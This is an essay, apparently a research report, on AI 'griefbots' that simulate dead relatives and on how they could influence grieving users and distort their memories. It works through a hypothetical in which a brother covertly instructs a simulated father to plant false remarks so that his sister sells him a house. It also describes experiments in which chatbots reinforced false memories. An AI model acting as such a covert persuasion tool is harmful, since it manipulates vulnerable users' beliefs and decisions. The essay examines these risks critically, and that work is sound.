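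Clark and Lewandowsky point out that the official was a fictional character, so people may have answered as they would about a film villain, whom viewers consider guilty even though they know the film is made up. Users of a simulated relative could do the same. Someone who says "Dad thinks I should sell" may be pretending, and only a decision with real consequences would show whether they were. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study of more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized the videos were fake. This suggests that pretending isn't the whole explanation, though thinking less of a politician has no consequences for the viewer.

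Another reply is that when something talks, people treat it as a person, whatever they believe about it. "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you,'" one of the Colorado participants said. Belief also comes in degrees. In *The Role of Spirituality during Suicide Bereavement*, a 62-year-old woman called Dalia recalls oversleeping and feeling a dead man nudge the bed with his knee to get her up for work. She suspects that her own subconscious woke her, but says she wants to believe it was him.

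The objection fails mainly because the reply can influence Helen even if she knows that a computer wrote it. She only has to believe that it is a good guess at what her father would have said, much as she might if she asked his oldest friend. The man who asked about his path said "That sounds like him" to a narrator that never claimed to be his grandfather. A label saying that the father is an AI corrects a mistake that few users make, but it doesn't stop them from overestimating how well the AI can guess what he would have said.

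### When the imitation weakens the message

A bad imitation can lose any authority it might have gained from the dead relative. One of the Colorado participants was chatting with a simulation of his stepfather when it greeted him with a word the stepfather would never have used. According to CU Boulder, the word was "champ" and he nearly called off the session. "Once it sounded off, I just couldn't get back into it," he said, even though the simulation had the facts of his stepfather's background right. The same greeting from an ordinary chatbot could have been only annoying, since he wouldn't have expected it to sound like his stepfather.

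Some errors did less damage. The woman whose grandmother had promised to visit noticed Spanish endearments that her grandmother wouldn't have used, but decided to overlook them. Manning and colleagues suggest that even a small error ends the illusion if it undermines the relationship as the user remembers it. This sensitivity protects people from clumsy simulations, but only for a while, because a simulation will usually stop saying "champ" once the user objects. It doesn't protect them from bad advice phrased the way the relative would have phrased it.

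Research on videos of dead strangers also counts against the idea that bringing someone back is persuasive in itself. Hang Lu and Haoran Chu made deepfakes of dead people speaking for campaigns against drunk driving and domestic violence. Citing a talk by Lu, Kumar (2023) reports in *Deepfakes for Good* that the videos reduced support for policy changes on both issues, though viewers who found them realistic or felt compassion were more supportive. The dead people had no history with the viewers, and so no standing with them. The result therefore doesn't contradict the premise that words attributed to a dead relative carry weight, but it does show that recreating a dead person can put people off.

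More realism doesn't necessarily give a simulation's words more weight either. In *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people either watched a deepfake of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie telling their life story or read the same story as text. The readers became more absorbed in the story, which led them to find it more credible. *Future You* (2025) compared text, voice and video versions of a chatbot that played the user's older self, and all three strengthened people's sense of connection with their future by similar amounts. A mother's cloned voice may still matter a great deal, but these studies don't show that it does.

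### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have given people the same advice from a simulated relative and from a plain chatbot. The closest experiment simulated the participants themselves. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some talked for 7 to 10 minutes with an avatar of themselves 30 years older, which spoke in a clone of their voice and described how well one of the options had turned out.

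Of the 38 people who met only the self who had taken option A, seven switched to A, compared with three of the 37 people in a control group who thought the decision over alone. The result for option B was similar, and neither difference was statistically significant. Even a larger sample could not have isolated the effect of the imitation, because the control group had no chatbot. An ordinary assistant making the same case might have been just as persuasive.

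A proper test has to measure what people choose, because their ratings of advice can be a poor guide to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants who discussed it with an AI rated their adviser as far more trustworthy and convincing than those who discussed it with a person. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. The advisers weren't trying to raise or lower donations, however, and a test of influence would need advice that favours a particular choice.

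Researchers could recruit people who lost a parent at least a year ago and offer each a real $100 bonus to divide between themselves and a charity. After a few minutes of ordinary conversation, a chatbot would advise them to give most of it away or keep most of it, depending on a coin toss. The central passage of advice would be the same for everyone except the pronouns.

| Group | Who gives the advice | Why include it |
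|---|---|---|
| Simulated parent, first person | The chatbot speaks as the parent | Measures the full effect of the imitation |
| Simulated parent, third person | A narrator reports what the parent would have advised | Tests whether an attributed opinion is enough |
| Invented older person | A warm character with no link to the user | Separates the parent's standing from mere warmth |
| Plain assistant | The chatbot speaks under its own name | Provides the baseline for leverage |
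| No advice | The chatbot talks about something neutral | Shows whether the advice moved anyone at all |

An experiment comparing a simulated parent with other chatbots would need to give them all the same background information about the user. Otherwise people might follow the simulated parent's advice more often only because it had more information. When Luettgau and colleagues gave participants' personal details to GPT-4o, the share who said they had followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, with no dead relative involved. The experiment should also use advice that many people would decline, because if three-quarters already follow a plain chatbot, a parent's name can't add much.

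The experiment would mainly measure how many dollars people moved in the recommended direction. Participants would also say beforehand what their parent would probably have advised. A simulation gives its controller limited power if it can move people only towards advice they already expected from their parent, but a good deal more if it can persuade them to spend extravagantly when their parent was thrifty.

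The analysis has to include people who found the simulation unconvincing, such as those for whom it said "champ". Otherwise, it would measure the simulation's influence only where the imitation had worked. Afterwards, the researchers would tell participants that a coin toss had determined the advice and let them change how they had split the money. Anyone who then took the money back had presumably relied on the parent's supposed opinion, which is close to what a court would want to know about Helen.

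By the standard calculation, an experiment needs about 400 bereaved volunteers per group, or 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. A much smaller experiment that found no difference would prove little. A large one would cast serious doubt on the premise if it found the simulated parent and the plain assistant equally persuasive, with an error margin narrow enough to rule out any difference that mattered. So would a finding that the invented older person was as persuasive as the simulated parent, since warmth would then explain the effect.

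Even a clear negative result about a $100 bonus wouldn't show that the same is true of family property. Helen may feel that she owes her father a great deal when she makes decisions about his kitchen, even if she feels no obligation to him over a researcher's money.

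## Whether grief makes people easier to influence

People often advise widows and widowers to make no big decisions in the first year. The advice assumes that grief impairs judgment, which is broader than the argument's second premise, that grief lowers resistance to influence. For example, Helen might sell her father's house for too little because she was too tired to get a second valuation, even though nobody had influenced her.

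### What theories of grief imply about simulations

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists expected mourners to recover by detaching themselves from the dead. The 1996 book *Continuing Bonds*, by Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman, argued instead that many people who cope well keep up a relationship with the person who died. They may keep the person's belongings, or imagine what the person would have said about a new job. According to *The digital afterlife* (Moriuchi, Hollebeek and colleagues, 2026), mourners at first look for the dead person's presence in the world around them, and gradually come to carry the relationship mostly in memory.

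On this view, talking to a dead father is not unhealthy, with or without software. The worry is how the software affects the relationship the user already has with him in her head. Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, interviewed a man who had simulated his fiancée eight years after her death. He used the bot to refresh his memory of her, "so that I could connect with the memory." Rebecca Nolan, who lost her father when she was 14, had the opposite experience. For years she silently told him about her life and imagined his replies. Fifteen years after his death, she made a bot with his voice. She told Beauchemin that he now seems to live in a computer instead of in her, and she wishes she had never made the bot.

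Someone in Nolan's position may also be easier to mislead, though this is a guess. A daughter who has stopped imagining how her father would answer has less to compare the simulation with, so she may be less likely to notice when its answer differs from his.

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's 1999 dual process model describes mourners as alternating between facing the loss, for instance by crying or looking at photographs, and dealing with the life it has left them, such as the bills a husband always paid. They also take breaks from both. In this model, people get into difficulty when they stop moving back and forth. A simulation that is available all night makes it easy to stay with the loss, although a widow can also use one for practical matters, such as asking her simulated husband about the boiler. Practical matters also include decisions about money. Someone who began talking to a simulation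 for comfort may soon be asking it about the house, the insurance or a new partner.

A minority of mourners remain in severe and disabling grief. The World Health Organization included prolonged grief disorder in its diagnostic manual, ICD-11, in 2018, and American psychiatrists added it to theirs, DSM-5-TR, in 2022. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* notes that the two definitions overlap only moderately. Eisma, Rosner and Comtesse (2020), in *ICD-11 Prolonged Grief Disorder Criteria*, point out that the ICD-11 rule is loose because it requires only one of ten further symptoms.

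| | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time since the death | 6 months | 12 months (6 for children) |
| Core symptom | Persistent, pervasive longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them | Intense yearning or preoccupation, nearly every day for at least the last month |
| Further symptoms | Any of ten signs of intense emotional pain, such as guilt, anger or difficulty accepting the death | At least three of eight, such as disbelief, numbness or intense loneliness |
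| Effect on daily life | Significant impairment, beyond what the person's culture would expect | Significant distress or impairment, beyond what the person's culture would expect |

Estimates of how many bereaved people have prolonged grief disorder differ about threefold. *On the Classification and Reporting of Prolonged Grief* cites a 2021 survey by Rosner and colleagues that found rates of 4.2% under the ICD-11 rules and 3.3% under the DSM-5-TR rules, using a questionnaire not designed for either manual. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the widely quoted figure of 9.8% after natural deaths, and 49% after violent or other unnatural deaths. The 9.8% comes from research that predates both manuals' definitions, so the lower figures are probably closer to what a clinician would diagnose today.

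The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder after deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic is harder to assess. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) pooled studies that were supposed to use the current criteria in *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In September, Eisma (2026) objected in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence* that some of the studies had not used those criteria, and urged readers to treat the results much more cautiously.

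People with the disorder would probably find a simulation attractive and hard to leave, because it offers the company they long for. Someone who has trouble accepting a death may also be more inclined to treat the simulation as the dead person. But neither manual lists poor judgment or a readiness to obey among the symptoms, so a diagnosis shows that Helen is suffering badly, not that she can't tell a good price from a bad one.

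### Attention, memory and money

Much of the research on thinking in bereavement measures concentration and memory. According to *An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief*, thoughts of the dead person typically peak about a month after the loss, then ease until six to twelve months after it. During this time, mourners are also unusually alert to possible signs of the person. A message in a dead father's style would presumably get his grieving child's full attention in those months, when little else does.

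Older people who have lost a spouse do worse on some laboratory tasks. Bi, Kou and colleagues (2022), in *Widowhood Impairs Emotional Cognition Among Elderly*, compared 44 widowed older people with 44 who had not lost a spouse. The widowed group searched less efficiently for a particular face among others, whatever its expression. It was also worse at remembering sad and angry faces, but not happy ones. *Why do mothers never stop grieving for their deceased children?* reports that grieving mothers recalled fewer words from a list than other women did, and more often "recognized" words that had not been on it. Their working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds, was normal.

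Rubinstein and Zelinski (2024), in *Examining Cognitive Function in Bereaved Older Parents*, used survey data on 5,265 Americans over 50 and found that those who had lost a child had lower cognitive scores. They identified depressive symptoms as one link between the loss and the scores, so depression may account for part of the difference.

Grief can seriously affect everyday life. *The Impact of Suicide Bereavement on Educational and Occupational Functioning* draws on written answers from 460 adults. The respondents described trouble with concentration and motivation more prominently than emotional problems, which surprised the researchers. One 21-year-old man, whose partner had died less than a year earlier, would stare at the same page until the day was over.

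None of these people received advice or had to resist a sales pitch, and it isn't clear whether poor concentration would make them easier or harder to influence. If Helen can't get through a surveyor's report, she may rely instead on a short sentence in a familiar voice. She may equally put the report away and not sell at all. Ordinary chatbots seem to be so persuasive because they use long, fact-filled arguments, which might even work less well on her than on someone who can follow them.

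Research on fraud comes closer to measuring influence, because a fraudster has to persuade the victim. *Loneliest Seniors Vulnerable to Fraud*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a study in which 14% of the older people who were most depressed and least satisfied with their social lives had been defrauded, compared with 4% of older people overall. Being defrauded could itself make a person depressed and withdrawn, so these figures don't show which came first. *Social dissatisfaction predicts vulnerability to financial exploitation in older adults*, from the Keck School of Medicine of USC, describes research that followed the same people over time. When someone's loneliness or social problems increased, their psychological vulnerability to exploitation tended to rise two weeks later. That supports loneliness as a cause, though the research measured vulnerability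 rather than money lost.

Loneliness is common after bereavement, but many people experience one without the other. Misfortune itself has a weaker link with fraud. Sur (2021), in *Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization*, analyzed repeated surveys of older adults in the Rush Memory and Aging Project. Negative life events, which include more than deaths, were not associated with reports of having been defrauded. They were associated with greater susceptibility to scams, but not after the analysis adjusted for other differences between people. High well-being and low loneliness were associated with slightly lower susceptibility, especially among people who were widowed, divorced or had never married.

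Sur also found, unexpectedly, that people with steadier social support were more likely to report fraud. Perhaps they were more willing to admit they had been defrauded. But people who offer support may also want something, and Martin is one of Helen's closest supporters.

A high rate of fraud against recent widows would not by itself show that grief had made them suggestible, because scammers also seek them out. According to a Fox News consumer column, obituaries name surviving spouses, and scammers use public records and data brokers to build lists of people who have just been widowed. A widow who gets ten times as many fraudulent calls as her married neighbor could be just as skeptical and still lose money more often.

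There is decent evidence that grief impairs attention and memory in some people, and some evidence that lonely and depressed people are easier to defraud. It is plausible but unproven that grief makes people easier to influence. The $100 experiment proposed for measuring a simulated parent's influence wouldn't settle this, because its volunteers would have lost the parent at least a year before. A test would need to include people in the first months after a death, with safeguards, and record how lonely each volunteer was, because researchers could otherwise mistake the effect of loneliness for the effect of grief.

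### Comfort and dependence among users

The early study by Xygkou and colleagues is still one of the few in which researchers asked mourners in detail about their own use of chatbots. Xygkou's team interviewed ten people, nine of them men. Five had used a chatbot as a simulation of the dead person, starting between two months and eight years after the death. The others mostly used Replika as a friend or romantic partner.

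Nearly all of the bereaved users valued their simulations. One woman turned to her simulated father late at night, when she was alone and didn't want to repeat herself to her family. One man, who had never been close to his father, used the simulation to finally have the conversation they had avoided. It asked whether it could pray for him, as his father would have, and the prayer touched him. A widower who had been close to suicide credited his Replika girlfriend with saving his life. With the chatbot's encouragement, he started having coffee at his parents' house again, and then going to restaurants.

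The researchers had worried that users would withdraw from other people, but many users said they still put their friends, families and therapists first. The woman who talked to her simulated father at night said that talking to her family had helped her more.

Some of what these users described does suggest lowered resistance. They tended to excuse a simulation's mistakes as lapses the dead person might have had, or as part of that person's character. They were more forgiving than the man in the Colorado study who couldn't overlook the word "champ". This could make bad advice easier to accept, because users could dismiss a strange answer as typical of the person. The man who had simulated his fiancée said of people in active grief, "you're not in your right mindset," and thought they might use such a tool in a way that set back their grieving.

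Xygkou and colleagues' sample can't show how common the benefits or the problems are. They recruited people who were already using chatbots, with help from the developers of Project December and Replika, and so found nobody who had tried a chatbot and failed to connect with it. They ask readers to treat any claim of benefit with caution.

Later findings are more mixed, though much of the research concerns people who have never used a simulation. One of the users interviewed by Li and Lan called hers a crutch, which suggests both support and the risk of relying on it for too long. Lu and colleagues interviewed 25 university graduates in Guangdong, 23 of whom had been bereaved, about simulations in general. The graduates thought that feeling the person was still there would bring comfort but could also create dependence, and that the effect would depend largely on whether a mourner was ready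 for it.

Dependence gives people a reason to comply with the simulation. Someone who can't face an evening without it will be reluctant to quarrel with it, much as people avoid arguments with a relative they live with. But none of these interview studies set out to test whether the heaviest users were also the most compliant.

There seem to be no controlled or long-term trials of simulated relatives. *Bereavement support with the use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reviewed 12 publications, six of them about conversational agents and imitations of the dead. These were ethical or philosophical discussions, apart from an analysis of one case, a mother who met a virtual figure of her seven-year-old daughter. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 articles and found reductions in grief and depression. But the articles covered online therapy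 and support groups as well as chatbots, so the review doesn't show that simulations caused the reductions. Aarhus University's ongoing interview project, *Conversations with the dead*, also starts from the premise that researchers know little about how griefbots affect mourners.

A trial of whether grief makes people easier to influence would be feasible. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a trial with 254 adults who had been through a romantic breakup. A single session with a chatbot that helped them see the breakup differently reduced their distress, and the improvement lasted. The chatbot did not imitate the former partner. The result shows that one conversation can change how an unhappy person thinks about a loss, which is encouraging for therapy but less so when the purpose is to sell something. The trial doesn't show that unhappy people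 change their minds more easily than others, because everyone in it had been through a breakup.

### The charge of paternalism

Many mourners would resent this concern. They are adults who arrange funerals, settle estates and go back to work, and nobody proposes to supervise their visits to a grave. A Character.ai user quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) said that using simulations is "not really very different" from talking at graves.

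The objection has some force. About 60% of mourners adjust with only the support of family and friends, according to *A rapid review of the evidence for online interventions for bereavement support* (Finucane, Canny and colleagues, 2024). Many users are also years past the death. Nolan waited 15 years, and some of Manning and colleagues' participants had lost the person more than 20 years earlier.

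Moriuchi and colleagues showed 197 bereaved Americans a two-minute film of a mother meeting her dead daughter in virtual reality, and asked whether they would use something similar. None had used such technology before. People who felt a stronger bond with the person they had lost were more interested, but only if the death was within roughly the last seven or eight years. Preoccupation with the dead usually eases within six to twelve months, so a good many likely users are no longer in acute grief.

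Calling a grieving person "vulnerable" can also harm her, because treating grief as a reason to discount her choices means discounting her refusals as well as her agreements. If Helen decides not to sell, Martin could tell the family that she hasn't been thinking straight since the funeral and that somebody should decide for her.

But the comparison with graves leaves out who writes the simulation's replies, and some mourners may need protection even if the objection is right. Vulnerability seems to vary from person to person, since loneliness and depression are better predictors of being defrauded than misfortune is. It probably also varies over time, though people don't recover on a fixed schedule. The USC research suggests that the same person can be more vulnerable in one fortnight than the next.

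The person's relationship with the dead relative matters too. Xygkou and colleagues found that people who had lost someone suddenly, or had a difficult relationship with them, were more inclined to seek to talk to a simulation. A son whose father never approved of him may want that approval as badly after 20 years as after 20 days, so time since the death would be a poor measure of how much a simulated father could influence him.

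This makes it hard to justify a rule that restricts every mourner because some are at risk. If 4% of mourners have prolonged grief disorder, banning simulations for every mourner would affect 24 people without the disorder for each person with it. At 10%, it would affect nine. Some of those people would be vulnerable for other reasons, but many would lose a comfort that does them no harm. Age limits and waiting periods after a death are milder, though a one-year waiting period would have made no difference to Nolan.

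Restricting only vulnerable users would require somebody to identify them. Many people with the disorder never see a clinician, and relying on a diagnosis would miss others who are vulnerable but don't meet the criteria, such as a lonely widower. A provider could screen users by asking how lonely they are and how often they think about the dead person, but it would then have a list of the customers who are easiest to influence.

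A rule for everyone is easier to defend if it restricts what controllers may do and leaves mourners free to use the simulation. Banning secret instructions like Martin's would protect Helen if she is struggling, and she would lose nothing if she is coping well. The ban would make sense even if grief didn't make people easier to influence, because a person who isn't grieving still has an interest in knowing who wrote the opinion of the house that the simulation presents as her father's.

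## How a simulation can change memories of the dead

Helen can check what the simulation of her father says about him against outside evidence, such as a letter or an aunt who was there, or against her own memory. Few replies seem worth calling an aunt about, so she mostly relies on memory. The argument's third premise, that the user can't check what a simulation says about the dead person, therefore depends on how accurate her memory remains. If months of conversation change what Helen remembers, she becomes less able to check the simulation's replies the longer she uses it.

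Some statements are also easier to check than others. Her father's date of birth is on his passport. She may be the only person who remembers a walk they took together, and perhaps only he knew what he hoped would happen to the house. The premise is false for the date of birth, which Martin has no reason to lie about, and close to true for the hope about the house.

Memory distortion occurs when a simulation's inventions become part of what a user remembers or believes about the dead person. Helen could come to remember an afternoon that never happened. She could also come to believe that her father wanted Martin to have the house, without remembering any occasion when he said so, and that belief alone could be enough to make her sell.

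### What 26 users in China reported

Li and Lan give the most detailed account of how a simulation might change memories of the dead. They interviewed 26 people by audio call, for 40 minutes to an hour each. All had talked to a simulation for at least a month, and half for more than six months. Thirteen had simulated a grandparent and seven a parent. The other six had simulated a boyfriend, an uncle, a brother, a friend, a teacher and a celebrity.

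The users chose what to tell the chatbot. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love, and one man supplied his friend's favorite phrases. Because the chatbot built its replies from this material, the same episodes kept coming up. A 19-year-old said many memories of her grandmother had felt vague when she tried to recall them alone, and the conversations had "deepened" them. That may be a benefit, but users don't revisit the episodes they leave out, so their picture of the person can become lopsided even if every reply is true.

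When a reply sounded wrong, users tended to correct it and carry on. A 40-year-old woman told her simulated father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man whose simulated uncle forgot things decided that this was normal at his uncle's age and left the errors uncorrected. Users can only correct mistakes they notice. Their corrections also bring the simulation closer to their idea of the person, who may have been less kind in reality.

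The woman who corrected her simulated father also said she would "gradually forget" his stubborn and stern side, because "I don't want my father to become like that." Li and Lan found that users often played down faults like these. This idealization could change the advice a simulation gives. If Helen's father kept bailing Martin out but complained bitterly about it, a version of him that is only generous will much more readily support Martin getting the house cheaply.

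Invented details became harder to avoid once users brought new material into the conversation. A 20-year-old man showed his simulated grandfather recent photos of his village and felt that their relationship was continuing. The woman with the windy-day memory had shown her simulated grandmother an old photo. Speaking as her grandmother, the simulation replied that it had told her to wear her scarf that day, but she had wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead. She didn't remember this but couldn't rule it out.

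She became less sure of her own memory, which was the only check she had, but she didn't come to believe in the scarf, so this isn't quite a false memory. Li and Lan conclude more broadly that invented stories gradually become more prominent than real recollections, but their evidence is thin. They didn't test anyone's memory before and after, or compare it with diaries or relatives' accounts. One of their interview questions, whether the conversations had "subtly influenced" the user's actual memories, was somewhat leading. On the other hand, anyone who had come to fully believe an invented story would have had nothing to report. The interviews show how memories might change, but not how often this happens.

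### Why true statements help false ones

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, has set out the most careful argument that simulations distort memory. Her paper, *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, appeared in the journal Philosophy & Technology on November 3, 2026. As SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) reports it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The replies of a generative simulation mix accurate statements about the dead person with extrapolations and inventions.
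2. All of them come through the same interface, in the same style and from the same apparent speaker, so users can't tell them apart by how they are presented. Ward calls this "boundary conflation".
3. Users recognize some of the statements as true, and this leads them to accept others that they can't confirm.
4. As a result, part of what shapes their idea of the dead person comes from the software.

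Ward compares the user to someone reading a biography, presented as factual, of an author they know well. Much of it matches what the reader already knows, so they also believe the parts that are new to them. If the biographer made up some of those parts without saying so, the reader's picture of the author changes, and they can't tell which changes to distrust.

The comparison works less well for a close relative. Helen knew her father for decades and would reject a claim that he loved opera, so the inventions she accepts will mostly be in character. This limits how far a single remark can mislead her. But "I never wanted strangers in that kitchen" would be in character for many fathers. Small errors can also add up. If a simulation made three plausible inventions an evening and Helen caught nine out of ten, she would still have accepted 30 after 100 evenings.

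Ward lists three factors that make the problem worse. Users overestimate how accurate language models are, they tend to think a source that responds is more capable than one that doesn't, and grief can impair their thinking. Grief doesn't impair every mourner's thinking, but the first two factors would apply just as much to someone whose father died 20 years ago.

Some users say they want a feeling of closeness from a simulation, not information. Ward replies that they get information anyway. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought of it, whereas a photograph contains no new claims about him. Ward's point seems right for users who regard the replies as good guesses, but it is less clear for those who treat the conversation as a kind of theater.

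Ward concedes that the risk depends on design. Services that only play back recordings mostly avoid it. A generative simulation could decline to describe events that aren't in its data, or it could label what it has made up. It could also speak as a narrator. Manning and colleagues report that participants in the Colorado study preferred a narrator for engaging with their memories, though they often forgot that it was one. If better designs are feasible, a provider that ignores them is careless in the sense relevant to manipulation, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

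### Experiments in which chatbots planted false memories

Ward's argument is philosophical, but psychologists have tested whether a chatbot's false statements end up in people's memories. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

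One group answered these questions in a written survey, and another answered them to a chatbot that followed a script. A third group talked to a generative chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot told them they were correct and added that the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later.

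| Group | False details accepted at first | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, so people who talked to the generative chatbot accepted 1.82 of the five on average. They were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and remained more confident a week later. The difference between the scripted chatbot and the survey was small enough to be due to chance. So a chat window seems to add little by itself, and the harm came from the generative chatbot agreeing with people and elaborating on their mistakes.

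Without any chatbot, the control group's errors nearly doubled in a week, narrowing the gap between the two groups from about 26 percentage points to 16. Memories of a video evidently decay quickly, and people fill in the missing parts on their own.

*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. GPT-4o then gave some of them a summary of the article and discussed it with others. In half of these groups, it mixed in false claims. People who discussed the article with the misleading chatbot formed the most false memories of it and remembered the least of what it actually said. A misleading summary had a much weaker effect, which may have been due to chance.

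The misleading conversation also made people less confident in their correct memories, somewhat like the woman who began to doubt her memory of the windy day. Chan and colleagues, however, found no such loss of confidence.

A summary can do more harm than that experiment suggests. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno showed 331 people an animation of a car hitting a pedestrian and, a day later, had them read a description of it. According to Monavista Daily's Russian news report *Искусственный интеллект меняет восприятие памяти человека* (2026), 83.6% answered correctly after an accurate description and 44.8% after a false one. It made no difference whether a person or an AI had written the description.

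Such errors can happen without anyone intending them. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries, 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision.

### How far the results apply to a relative

Forgetting how some robbers arrived is very different from forgetting what one's father was like. The participants had seen the video once and had no reason to care about it. Helen has thousands of memories of her father, and many of them support one another, so a chatbot is unlikely to make her forget that he was careful with money by implying otherwise. It could more easily make her believe a false detail about one afternoon 20 years ago, since she may remember that afternoon no better than the participants remembered the video.

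The generative chatbot in the robbery experiment behaved much as a simulated relative might. Chatbots playing a character tend to go along with what the user says. If Helen types, "Didn't you once promise Martin the house?", the simulation could easily answer, "I did, love, the summer we fixed the roof." Helen mentioned the promise as something she half remembered, and the reply confirms it and adds when it happened. Helen would also have months of such conversations, compared with 10 to 20 minutes in the experiment, and she can't replay her childhood to check what happened.

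Pictures could increase the risk. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) reports that AI-edited images and videos can implant false memories, which is a reason for caution about services that animate old family photos. The paper also points out that older methods of planting memories needed a person to gain the participant's trust and guide them through the process, which limited the methods' reach. A simulated relative starts with much of that trust and doesn't need a researcher present.

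The experiments mostly measured answers on a test, and someone who says yes to a false detail may simply think the chatbot was right, without picturing the detail. This difference is important for legal testimony but hardly matters for Helen's decision, because she will act on what she believes her father wanted, whether or not she can picture him saying it.

### How a series of remarks could sell a house

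In the original story, Helen asked the simulation whether to sell to Martin and it told her to. Martin could influence her more subtly by secretly instructing the chatbot never to give advice about the house, but to mention whenever it fits how close he and their father were and how much the house meant to both men.

In the first week, Helen talks about clearing out the garage, and the simulation of her father says he put up the shelves with Martin, which is true. When she complains about a leak two weeks later, it says Martin went up the ladder with him every autumn, though Martin helped only once. In December it says he used to imagine that after he died, Martin would carve the turkey at the table. Her father never told anyone this. Then she shares an old photo of the kitchen, and the simulation replies, "I told you that day I'd hate to see strangers in here." She isn't sure her father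 said this, but it sounds like him.

None of these remarks is a request. By the time she decides about the house, she no longer needs to consult the simulation. She tells her aunt that Dad always wanted Martin to have it, and she believes it. She weighs her father's wish against the $100,000 she would lose and sells to Martin. Her reasoning is sound, but it starts from a belief that Martin arranged for her to have. The choice feels like her own, and if a lawyer asked whether anyone had pressured her, she would honestly say no.

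People seem to be poor judges of what has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who had both user reviews and AI summaries said they trusted the reviews more. But the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. Being skeptical of the simulation might therefore not protect Helen if she doesn't notice that it has changed her mind.

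This influence would also be hard to undo. If Helen found Martin's instructions after a single piece of advice, she could ignore that advice. After three months of remarks, she would have to work out which of her beliefs about her father came from the simulation, and the true story about the shelves would be mixed up with the invented one about the turkey.

Helen might even be glad of what she did. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix, in *Below Belief* (2026), argues that theories that treat manipulation as bypassing or exploiting deliberation can't explain why something still seems wrong when the manipulated person endorses who she has become. Delacroix thinks these theories overlook a person's ability to notice that something matters when none of her habits prompt her to. Helen might lose some of this ability. If she found an old bank statement showing how much her father had lent Martin,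 she might put it back in the drawer without wondering how he had felt about lending the money.

The example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no documented case like it. No experiment has shown that an invented memory of a relative changed a decision about money. The eight-week experiment on basic income suggests that covert remarks have little effect, but its chatbot was arguing about a policy, whereas the simulation tells Helen about her father. She brings him up every evening, and she may not realize there is anything to dispute.

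### Families misremember the dead too

People distorted their memories of the dead long before chatbots. Eulogies leave out faults such as heavy drinking, and siblings disagree about who was the favorite. Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive (people partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it) and that hearing a sibling's version or imagining a parent's reaction can change a memory.

Suggestions from other people can create false memories. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment of the 1990s, researchers gave participants short accounts of events from their childhood, supposedly supplied by a relative. Most were true, but one, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. According to Chan and colleagues, 25% of participants came to report a false memory of getting lost, as did 35% in a larger recent replication. The true stories may have made the false one more believable,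 which would fit Ward's argument.

Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis that pooled eight experiments of this type, with 423 participants. About 30% formed a false memory, and a further 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened. The rate of false memories rose to 46% when the suggestion included details from the person's own life, the person was asked to imagine the event, and no photo of it was shown. A conversation with a simulated mother about one's childhood could easily meet all of these conditions, as could a conversation with a persuasive living relative.

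The objection is right that people can believe a false story without software. If Martin told Helen over dinner that their father had wanted him to have the house, she might well come to remember it that way. But she would know that the story came from Martin and that he wanted the house, and her aunt might be there to contradict him. When Helen hears the same story from the simulation, it seems to come from her father, the one person who would know, and nobody else is in the conversation. The simulation also wasn't present for the events it describes, whereas an aunt who misremembers a day in the kitchen was.

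Imagining her father's reply is safer in one respect, because Helen knows at the time that she is making it up. But she could forget this later, and by then her imagined father may agree with her more than her real father did.

Simulations may sometimes be more accurate than families. Relatives can repeat a flattering story about a father for 40 years because nobody dares to challenge it, and a system that quoted his letters might correct it. A comforting distortion may also be worth having. One of Li and Lan's interviewees felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. The simulation seemed to forgive her, and she felt much better even though she knew it wasn't real.

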